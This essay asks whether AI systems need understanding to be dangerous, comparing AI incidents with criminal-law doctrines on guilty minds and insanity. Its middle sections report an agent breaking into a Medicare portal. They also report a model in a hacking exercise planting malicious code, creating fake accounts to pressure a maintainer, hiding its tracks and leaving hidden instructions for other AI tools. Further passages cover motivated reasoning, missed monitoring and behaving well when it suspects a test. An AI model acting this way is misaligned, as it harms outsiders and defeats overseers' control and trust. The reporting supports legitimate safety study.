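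Translation starts from a finished original, so it may not persuade someone who doubts that models can reason. Mathematics is better evidence. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, large AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The Olympiad sets new problems every year and asks for full proofs, so a contestant cannot just copy a known answer. Whatever happens inside these systems, they can build a chain of steps in which each step depends on the ones before it. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so a system that works in Lean gets the kind of feedback that the compiler gave Claude.

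### The Medicare portal

None of that work was harmful. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened, partly from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

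The agent got the portal's server to run instructions it sent through the public reporting page, without using an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

The agent created a test file on the server and read it back, which is an ordinary way to check for write access. This gave it evidence of what its action had changed, the step Saba said a language model could not take. Perhaps the agent knew nothing in Saba's sense, but it could still write to the server.

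In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the incident and says that its models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to during internal training and evaluation. None of the published accounts suggests that anyone told the agent to break in. It did so as a means to an ordinary task, and it kept trying after failing at the first agency. Boudry doubted that existing systems would behave in the way Bostrom described, but this one did, on a modest scale. The agent was after health statistics, and nothing suggests that it had a lasting hostile aim or would have gone on attacking Australian websites once it had them.

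The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything or kept a way back in. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public. Much of what people know about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the story looks, but Services Australia's staff confirmed that the weakness was real.

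The dates of the breach matter more for judging future danger than the data involved. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and the company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. Nobody seems to have noticed this successful attempt for weeks, so it is more plausible than it seemed that failed attempts would go unnoticed, as the calculation about repeated attempts assumed.

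Other systems have behaved in similar ways. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's models were given a benchmark of hacking ability to complete and accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had classed two of them as critical but took months to discover or disclose them. A few such cases in billions of runs is a very low rate, but the true rate may be higher because reviews can miss cases.

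Landgrebe and Smith could say that the Medicare agent showed no intelligence, because it was applying techniques it had learned in training. They may well be right, but a system can do harm with techniques it didn't invent, as most human burglars do.

### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

The gap between what models can explain and what they can do is better evidence for the sceptics. Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this gap "Potemkin understanding". In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, they asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but they often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples of the same concepts. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled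 a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

A person who made that mistake would probably not have understood the explanation. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4o whether its word rhymed, it correctly said no. The model could detect the error but had not checked for it, and an agent instructed to check might have caught it. The seven models are also well behind those of late 2026, so their exact failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

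Newer models still have trouble judging their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

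In research, no compiler can show which finding matters most, so the model may have to check its own work, and it might settle for its first attempt or overlook the most important result. Saba's argument is strongest here if the claim that a model "cannot decide what is true" is weakened to "may be unable to tell whether its own work is good". A system that had to rely on its own judgement to carry out a long deception could make the same kinds of mistake, and its victims would have time to notice.

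The essay in The Yale Review distinguishes the skill of AI systems from a deep, humanlike understanding of language and the world. The word "jagged" in its title also describes the danger. A system's failures limit the harm it can do where feedback is slow, where a single mistake exposes the attempt, or where success depends on judging people over months. They limit it much less where the system can test each step in seconds and easily try again, as it often can when attacking software. This boundary moves when someone gives an agent a new test, sensor or simulator, because the agent can then check its work on tasks where it previously couldn't.

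Uneven ability also makes an AI system's danger harder to judge. If a student cannot do long division, a teacher can safely assume she can't solve differential equations. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways, and that a model may misunderstand them differently. They were warning against inferring too much from a model's correct answers, but the warning applies equally to its mistakes. A model that gets a rhyme wrong may still be able to find a security flaw in a government server, so its failures at easy tasks are weak evidence that it is harmless.

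## Can a lack of understanding make a system more dangerous?

The failures that stop an AI system from completing a harmful plan can also cause harm when people use it for legitimate work, as most do. Similarly, a satnav with an out-of-date map would be no use for planning an invasion, but it can still send a lorry over a bridge that can't bear the weight.

### Unreliable systems with wide access

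In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the scientist Gary Marcus argued that a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems. Saba argued that language models of that generation could do no harm because they could not tell truth from falsehood. Marcus also thought the models were unreliable and doubted that they were a step towards general intelligence, but he thought they could do harm because companies were starting to connect them to other software. One start-up had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program.

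Marcus called this the risk from "mediocre AI". The risk grows with the number of people who use a system and with what the system can access. In his view, "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and power often depends on access, so even an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

Only the accidents in his essay, however, depend on what the models lack. Much of the essay is about criminals, and there the danger comes from what the models do well. A fraudster wants convincing emails, so a model that wrote bad ones would be safer.

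Models know far more than they did in 2023, but some still guess when they don't know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But accuracy counts correct answers, so it doesn't show how often a model guesses when it should decline to answer.

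That matters to a user. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the other 40, and the second on 5 per cent.

First model: 0.6 × 40 = 24 wrong answers, and 24 / (60 + 24) ≈ 29 per cent of its answers are wrong

Second model: 0.05 × 40 = 2 wrong answers, and 2 / (60 + 2) ≈ 3 per cent of its answers are wrong

The two models have the same amount of factual knowledge, but the second is much better at declining to answer questions outside its knowledge. That looks like a difference in functional understanding, since a system's internal states can track the limits of its knowledge. It may also be a difference in disposition. A student who loses no marks for wrong answers will guess even when she knows she doesn't have the answer, and training may have taught some models to do the same.

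A wrong guess is harmless in a quiz but can do harm when an agent acts on it. For example, an agent that guesses which of two folders holds duplicates and deletes that folder may destroy the only copy of a company's accounts if it guesses wrong.

A system can also be wrong about what its user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant, and commonly goes beyond its task. This is a commentator's impression, not a measured rate. If he is right, a system that gets better at solving problems does not reliably get better at understanding instructions, and a stronger agent that misreads a request can do more damage before anyone stops it.

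### Fluent answers and misplaced trust

People judge what others know partly from how they talk. Someone who can explain in detail how two medicines interact has usually studied the subject, because most people find it hard to bluff at that level. A language model can write a guess as smoothly as a fact, so the reader loses a clue that works fairly well with people. The Air Canada customer had no obvious way to tell from the chatbot's wording that its information was false.

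Misplaced trust also changes how much a system can affect. Suppose a firm uses an agent for 1,000 tasks a month and has an employee check each result. The agent improves, so the firm stops checking and gives it 100 times as much work.

Before: 1,000 tasks × 1/100 errors per task = 10 errors, most of which the employee catches

After: 100,000 tasks × 1/1,000 errors per task = 100 errors, which nobody catches

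The agent is now ten times more reliable per task, but the firm has more uncorrected errors than before. This happened because the firm extended its trust faster than the evidence justified, not because the improvement itself did harm.

People may also trust a system because they think it cares about them. VanRullen calls this the "Her" scenario, after the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. He points to documented cases of psychosis linked to AI, particularly among users who already had mental health problems, and warns that users might harm themselves or others for the sake of an AI's supposed interests. More commonly, people might spend time with chatbots instead of with each other. Such cases result partly from the system's lack of feeling and partly from the user's mistaken belief, since someone who knew that the chatbot felt nothing would have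 less reason to make sacrifices for it.

Criminals can exploit the same tendency. Marcus cites a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that language models can imitate a particular person's writing style, which helps fraudsters win victims' trust on a large scale.

### Are machines without empathy sociopaths?

Another worry is that a system with no moral understanding will hurt people because it doesn't care about their suffering. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, holds that consciousness is the root of empathy. He argues that a machine must be able to recognise that people are conscious in order to treat them with care, and that only a conscious machine can do this. "Without that capacity," he says, "our computers are sociopaths." He therefore thinks that people who fear AI should want to make it conscious as soon as possible. VanRullen found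 at least two AI companies that list artificial consciousness among their aims as a way to reduce existential risk.

VanRullen defines empathy as the ability to share and understand another being's feelings, and agrees that it seems to require consciousness. A system with empathy might choose on its own to avoid causing pain, in addition to obeying its training. But he doubts that consciousness would be enough. Empathy towards people might also require a body somewhat like ours, an ability to work out what others are thinking, or an equivalent of the brain's mirror neurons, which respond both when we act and when we see someone else act.

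Graziano's comparison with sociopaths also weakens his own argument. Human sociopaths are conscious. They feel pain and boredom, and many are good at working out what other people feel, so a lack of experience isn't what makes some of them dangerous. VanRullen adds that the gravest threats to humanity so far, such as nuclear weapons and global warming, have come from human beings. He also writes that consciousness could itself create a danger, because a conscious system might turn against people for treating it as a mindless tool.

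A lack of empathy does not always lead to harm either. A lift has no empathy, and its passengers rely on its brakes for safety. A system's disposition not to harm people protects them, and empathy is only one possible source of that disposition.

Graziano's argument is strongest in situations nobody foresaw. The brakes on a lift deal with a few known kinds of failure, but an agent on a long task may hurt people in ways its developers never thought to forbid. A person who cared about the victims would stop without needing a rule. Researchers can test whether an AI system would also stop.

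### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, gave seven models a hacking exercise. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure everything the models could do.

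UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing the code, and created several fake accounts to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find and follow.

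The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or told it not to. Errors in some prompts made the exercise look impossible to complete legitimately, but Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

A natural excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, and its notes did refer to real people as "personas". UK AISI first said it could not be certain what the model believed, then ran a series of replays to find out more. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the replays as a study of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

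### What the replays found

An agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They replaced its misleading words, so that "personas" became "people", and then added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, as well as a warning about consequences for real people. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while an offline simulator supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

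With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Other models showed the same gap. In the main comparison, all but one of the seven models, Claude Opus 5.5, frequently continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm real people. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

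They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver the code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
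| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, so it might have behaved worse in an easier scenario. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it reasoned that the results it was getting were fake.

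### Knowing that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

The replays suggest that Mythos 5 has a general problem with letting new facts change its plan, rather than that it knew the attack was wrong and didn't care. The 16 clarifications included a note that the attack could not lead to the flag. A ruthless agent that had taken in the whole summary would have dropped the attack as a waste of time, but Mythos 5 carried on. It failed to act on practical information as well as moral information.

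Järviniemi and colleagues explain the behaviour as "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The further an attack went, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence it encountered mostly suggested otherwise.

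One of these arguments bears directly on moral understanding. Mythos 5 reasoned that the designers of a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The moral premise is correct, but the model used it to conclude that the attack was acceptable. It should have concluded that the attack was not part of the exercise.

So Mythos 5 could state the relevant moral facts, but they did not guide its actions. By the functional definition, its understanding was therefore partial. GPT-4o's failed rhyme was a milder case of this. The replays are evidence that Mythos 5 did not treat the wrongness of the attack as a reason to stop, but they don't prove that it couldn't. An embezzler who tells himself that the company will never miss the money, for example, can respond to moral reasons but fails to.

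About consciousness the replays show nothing either way. People make excuses for themselves all the time, and they are conscious.

The evidence is limited even as evidence about behaviour, because it comes only from hacking exercises and much of it is the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions helped a model finish its task, but they had no access to the details of that training.

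Anyone who had judged Mythos 5 by its answers would have thought it much safer than it was. The same problem affects the software companies use to monitor their agents. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a different incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### When better understanding makes things worse

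Some of this harm came from a lack of understanding. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. A model that realized it was on the real internet, and was disposed to stay within its task, would have stopped. These incidents seem to be rare. A review of 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an earlier scan found no others as serious.

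But the attack on the maintainer also depended on a good deal of understanding. Mythos 5 had to learn who maintained the project to choose whom to pressure, and it had to anticipate what a suspicious reader would look for to cover its tracks. A less capable agent would have been less dangerous in this respect, and the table has some evidence of this. The rate of attempts was 0 per cent for GPT-5.5, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It was also higher for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.8. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because stronger models met fewer obstacles they couldn't get past.

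Knowledge of people can likewise be used to help or to harm. In simulations by Anthropic, agents coached people to disclose confidential information and helped users commit fraud. Human wrongdoers are a clearer example. A confidence trickster succeeds because he knows what his victim hopes for, and a poisoner with a pharmacist's training is more dangerous than one without it.

A system that understands its own situation can also be harder to test. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment (Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2 per cent of runs). Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had really improved or had behaved well because they recognised the test. If they behaved well because they recognised it, then the better a model understands its situation, the less we can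 infer from its good behaviour in tests about its behaviour elsewhere.

Understanding can therefore make a system more or less dangerous. It can make the system less inclined to attempt something harmful but more likely to succeed when it does, and the overall danger depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a population of agents makes 100 attempts a year to break into other people's computers, and 10 per cent succeed. The agents then come to understand people and software better, and their success rate rises to 30 per cent.

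Before: 100 attempts × 10 per cent = 10 successful attacks

After, if attempts fall by half: 50 × 30 per cent = 15 successful attacks

After, if attempts fall by four-fifths: 20 × 30 per cent = 6 successful attacks

In this example, attempts have to fall by more than two-thirds before the agents become less dangerous. Clarifications that changed Mythos 5's answers did not reduce its attempts.

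## How does criminal law separate a harmful act from a guilty mind?

Criminal courts have distinguished danger from blame for centuries. Because a conviction can send a person to prison for years, prosecutors usually have to prove more than that the defendant caused harm. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that they generally need to prove both a criminal act (actus reus) and a guilty mind (mens rea).

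Dropping either requirement would lead to injustice. If courts needed no prohibited act, they could imprison a man for wishing his brother dead. A traveller who picks up a stranger's suitcase because she mistakes it for her own has done the outward part of theft, which is taking someone else's property. Courts could convict her if they did not also require a guilty state of mind.

### Four guilty states of mind

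The best-known list of guilty states of mind is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures to copy or adapt. The foreword to the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) lists 34 states whose new criminal codes the code had influenced to some degree. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) finds that its greatest influence on American criminal law came through its provisions on culpability, above all section 2.02. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, puts the code's four levels of culpability into state law.

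The definitions, which UMKC's *Model Penal Code* reprints, vary slightly between acts, circumstances and results. For a result such as a death, they are:

- *Purposely*: causing the death is the person's conscious object.
- *Knowingly*: the person is aware that the conduct is practically certain to cause the death.
- *Recklessly*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation.
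- *Negligently*: the person should be aware of such a risk but isn't, and missing it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

Proof of a higher level also counts as proof of any lower one. If the law that defines an offence doesn't name a level, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, although some minor offences require no guilty mind. Section 2.01 also requires that the person did something voluntarily or failed to do something the law required. Convulsions and movements during sleep don't count as voluntary, so the driver who hits a cyclist during a first seizure is not guilty, whatever his mental state.

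Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require the person to be aware of something, whereas a negligent person is at fault because she is unaware of the risk. "I didn't understand that it was dangerous" is therefore a good answer to a charge that requires recklessness, but it may amount to admitting fault if the charge requires only negligence.

Still, it only makes sense to say someone should have noticed a risk if she could have. We don't call a falling rock negligent, because it can't notice risks. Whether any of these four words could describe a computer program is a separate question.

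### One parcel and five couriers

Suppose a courier hands a woman a parcel of chocolates that someone has poisoned, and she eats one and dies. The table keeps those events the same and changes only the courier's state of mind. The offences come from the Code's homicide provisions in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*.

| The courier's state of mind | Level | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| He knows about the poison and wants her dead | Purpose | Murder, a first-degree felony |
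| He has nothing against her, but the sender has told him that the poison will kill her, and he wants the fee | Knowledge | Murder, a first-degree felony |
| He has read his employer's warnings about poisoned parcels and suspects that this is one, but he wants to finish his round | Recklessness | Manslaughter, a second-degree felony |
| His employer sent him several urgent warnings, and he ignored them all, so the risk never occurs to him | Negligence | Negligent homicide, a third-degree felony |
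| Nobody has warned him, and the parcel looks like any other | None of the four | No offence |

The same poisoned chocolates kill the woman in every row, but the offence changes because the courier deserves a different amount of blame.

Some of the boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. The Code treats the courier who wants her dead the same as the one who wants the fee, although many people would think one of them worse. If a jury decided that ignoring the warnings was ordinary carelessness rather than a gross deviation, the negligent courier would be guilty of nothing. According to vLex's *§ 31.10 Criminal Homicide*, negligent homicide wasn't a separate category at common law.

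A courier might also suspect that the box contains poison and deliberately not look. Under section 2.02, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it isn't so. If the courier thinks that poison is very probable, he can therefore count as knowing that it's there. To be guilty of a knowing killing, he would also have to be practically certain that she would die.

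Recklessness can amount to murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. A similar problem arose under California law in *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security recounts. Marjorie Knoller walked two large dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building, despite repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or other animals or been out of control. The dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway, and a jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder.

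The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge because he thought Knoller had to have known that death was highly probable. An appeal court thought it was enough that she had consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The state's supreme court chose a standard in between, requiring her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life. The judges disagreed about what state of mind the charge required, but their answers had no bearing on how dangerous the dogs were, and no one had to decide whether the dogs had guilty minds.

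### The innocent courier and the guilty sender

Lawyers call the courier in the last row an *innocent agent*, someone who carries out the physical part of another person's crime without the state of mind that would make him guilty of it. Under section 2.06 of the Code, a person who causes an "innocent or irresponsible" person to do something criminal is accountable for that act if he has the state of mind that the offence requires. So a sender who poisoned the chocolates to kill the woman is guilty of murder, even if he was in another city when the courier delivered them.

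The sender would be just as guilty if he had given the parcel to a small child, or to a man too ill to know what he was carrying. If he had used a drone, prosecutors wouldn't need section 2.06, because that section concerns the conduct of another person. They would argue that he killed her with the drone, much as they would if he had set a trap.

The courier's lack of understanding clears him of blame, but it also makes him more useful to the sender because the delivery is more likely to succeed. A courier who suspected poison might lose his nerve, and one who knew about it might go to the police or demand more money.

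There may also be no guilty person. If an unforeseeable accident at the factory had contaminated the chocolates, and nobody involved had been grossly careless, the woman would have died without anyone committing a homicide.

### Mistake and infancy

The innocent courier's ignorance makes him not guilty. vLex's *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains that under section 2.04 a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the state of mind required for an element of the offence. The same rule protects the traveller with the wrong suitcase. The defence shows that the prosecution has failed to prove part of its case.

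A mistake doesn't always clear the person completely. Suppose the courier thinks the poison he is delivering is smuggled cigarettes. He would still be committing a crime if he were right, so his mistake isn't a full defence under the Code, but it reduces the offence to the grade of the one he thought he was committing.

A mistake about the law is much less likely to excuse someone. A courier who knew about the poison couldn't defend himself by saying he didn't know murder was illegal. The Code makes only narrow exceptions, for instance when a law hasn't been published or when someone reasonably relies on a mistaken official statement of it.

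Young children have a broader defence. Section 4.10 of the Code prevents the criminal courts from convicting anyone who was under 16 at the time and leaves such cases to the juvenile court. In England, where the age of criminal responsibility is ten, the law treats all five-year-olds as unable to commit crimes, so nobody has to prove that a particular child misunderstood a particular act. Infancy is therefore an *exemption*, which means that the person can't be a candidate for blame at all, whereas the courier's mistake is an *excuse*, which means that he isn't to blame for this delivery but could be to blame for another.

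Neither defence implies that the person was harmless. A five-year-old with a loaded gun is blameless and extremely dangerous, partly because she doesn't understand what it does, so a sensible adult would take it away at once.

### Insanity

Insanity is the defence in which courts have looked most closely at what a defendant understood. In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten fatally shot Edward Drummond, the prime minister's private secretary. Medical witnesses testified that M'Naghten's delusions had left him with no sense of right and wrong and no control over acts connected with them. The jury found him not guilty on the ground of insanity. The House of Lords debated the verdict and then put five questions to the judges, whose answers became known as the M'Naghten rules.

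Under the House of Lords' *M'Naghten's Case*, everyone is presumed sane unless the defence proves that a disease of the mind so damaged the defendant's reason that he didn't know the "nature and quality" of his act, or didn't know that it was wrong. If he has a delusion about the facts but is otherwise sane, the court treats him as though the delusion were true. A man who kills because he imagines that his victim is about to kill him should go unpunished, since he would have been acting in self-defence. If he kills in revenge for an imagined injury to his reputation and fortune, he is punishable, because a real injury of that kind wouldn't have justified the killing.

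Mr Justice Maule answered separately. He complained that he had heard no argument and had no particular case in front of him, and he feared the answers would cause trouble when lawyers cited them in later trials.

English courts still apply the rules, and the Court of Appeal case *R v Keal* (2022) shows how narrow they are. The defendant attacked his father, mother and grandmother while psychotic. He apologised to his father during the attack and told his mother that it was the devil, not him. Four psychiatrists agreed that he knew what he was physically doing, but they split two to two on whether he knew it was wrong. The jury convicted him of attempted murder.

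Keal's lawyer argued that a man whose delusion leaves him no choice is no more to blame if he knows his act is wrong. The Court of Appeal rejected this, holding that the defendant must have known neither that his act was illegal nor that ordinary people would think it wrong, and that believing he had no choice is not enough. The judges doubted that they had the power to change such an old rule and thought Parliament should decide. The trial judge had given Keal a hospital order with restrictions, so he didn't go to an ordinary prison.

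The M'Naghten rules cover only part of moral understanding, something like grasping that an act is wrong. Section 4.01 of the Model Penal Code also covers the ability to act on that understanding. Under this section, people are not responsible if, because of a mental disease or defect, they lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that their conduct was criminal or wrongful, or to conform their conduct to the law. They needn't have lost that capacity completely. An abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct doesn't count as a mental disease or defect.

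American states differ over how much a defendant must have failed to understand to be acquitted. *Am I Going Insane or Did Kansas Abolish the Insanity Defense?* calls M'Naghten the predominant test in the United States. But Kansas, Alaska, Idaho, Montana and Utah acquit mentally ill defendants only if they couldn't form the state of mind the offence requires. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution permits this.

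During the argument in that case, Justice Stephen Breyer asked the lawyers to imagine two completely insane killers, one who thinks his victim is a dog and one who knows his victim is a person but thinks a dog told him to kill. Gleckel's commentary on the argument, *Kahler v. Kansas*, suggests that Breyer was trying to show that the line between them is arbitrary. Under Kansas law, a jury could acquit only the man who thought he was killing a dog. Yet if both men were still ill, their neighbours would have good reason to fear both, whatever the verdict.

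### Confinement without blame

People who don't understand their acts can still be dangerous, so courts don't simply release everyone they acquit on the ground of insanity. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Kahler* that defendants acquitted because they couldn't tell right from wrong almost always go to a mental health facility.

*Jones v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1983, began when Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. In March 1976 a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to St Elizabeths, a public mental hospital. By February 1977 he had spent more than a year in hospital. He argued that the authorities should either release him or give him the hearing that other people received before being committed indefinitely, which included a jury and a higher standard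 of proof.

Jones lost by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that because no court had convicted him, the government couldn't punish him, so the sentence he might have served was irrelevant. The government could confine him because he was ill and dangerous, but only until he recovered or was no longer dangerous. On this reasoning, someone who had killed but recovered quickly might leave within 50 days of the acquittal, while someone who had tried to steal a jacket might remain confined for years.

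The majority also observed that a state may punish a convicted criminal even if it is satisfied that he is unlikely to offend again. An elderly fraudster too ill to use a telephone could still deserve prison. A person can therefore be either dangerous or blameworthy without being both.

Deciding how much evidence of danger a court should need is harder. The majority in Jones's case thought that committing a criminal act "certainly indicates dangerousness", even when the act was a non-violent attempt at theft. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, objected that an insanity verdict alone did not justify holding someone indefinitely. Jones conceded that the government could hold him on the verdict alone for as long as a conviction would have allowed, but argued that after that it had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. This is a strong objection to inferring danger too easily,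 and it applies equally to inferring safety without evidence.

Nine years later, in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit on such confinement. A trial court had found Terry Foucha not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity. Doctors later concluded that he had probably had a temporary drug-induced psychosis and had recovered. He had an antisocial personality, which they didn't consider a mental illness, and he had been in several fights at the institution. One doctor said he wouldn't feel comfortable certifying that Foucha was safe. Louisiana kept him there because its law required him to prove that he was not dangerous.

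The Court ruled that a state may hold someone on the basis of an insanity acquittal only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, one of the five justices in the majority, wrote a separate opinion, reproduced by the O'Connor Institute. In it, she left open whether a state could detain a sane but dangerous person after such an acquittal if it tailored the detention to the continuing danger.

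The limit can require courts to release someone who is still considered dangerous. *Insanity Acquittees with Resolved Substance-Induced Psychosis* (2023) describes the case of Jamaal Edwards, who shot and killed his fiancée in 2013 during what seems to have been a temporary psychosis caused by a synthetic drug. A judge found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The psychosis later passed, but he assaulted patients and staff in hospital, and his risk of future violence was assessed as "clear and apparent". Because he no longer had a mental illness as Louisiana law defines it, the courts released him under house arrest, with electronic monitoring and weekly drug tests, but he broke these conditions within two weeks.

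In 2022 Louisiana's supreme court let Edwards's release stand, "reluctantly, with trepidation", because the judges believed the Constitution gave them no choice. They didn't think he was safe, and they urged the U.S. Supreme Court to reconsider the rule.

### How far this applies to AI systems

A court judges guilt by reconstructing what was in someone's mind when he acted, but it has to predict what he will do next to decide whether he is dangerous. Evidence about one may reveal little about the other. By the same reasoning, proof that Mythos 5 understood nothing when it attacked the software maintainer would be a reason not to blame it, but would not make it any less likely to attack again.

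The cases do not show that an AI system is like a psychiatric patient. The law presumes that a patient can understand until someone proves otherwise, and the patient may recover. He also has a right to liberty, which is the source of every limit in *Foucha*. Nobody has established that an AI system has such a right, so a company can withdraw a faulty agent without holding a release hearing every six months. Unlike a hospital, the company can also test the agent again in the same situation, as AISI did with its replays.

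An AI system couldn't be acquitted by reason of insanity under the Model Penal Code. Under the Code's definitions, reprinted by UMKC, a "person" may be a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an association, and an "act" is a bodily movement. An AI agent that writes a file to a government server is not a person and has no body to move, so the case would end before anyone considered its state of mind.

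The innocent courier is a closer comparison when a criminal uses an AI system to commit fraud or break into a network. The system's lack of understanding doesn't excuse the criminal, just as the courier's ignorance doesn't excuse the poisoner. But the comparison works less well for the breach of the Medicare portal, because nobody seems to have wanted the agent to break in. Finding a guilty mind in that case would require showing that the people who built and ran the agent were reckless or negligent, and they may have been neither.

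## Why does the law sometimes hold people liable without a guilty mind?

Most criminal charges fail if nobody behind the harmful act was reckless or even careless. A few succeed anyway because they involve *strict liability* offences, which don't require a guilty mind for every part of the wrong. For example, a butcher who sells bad meat may be guilty even though he honestly believed it was fresh.

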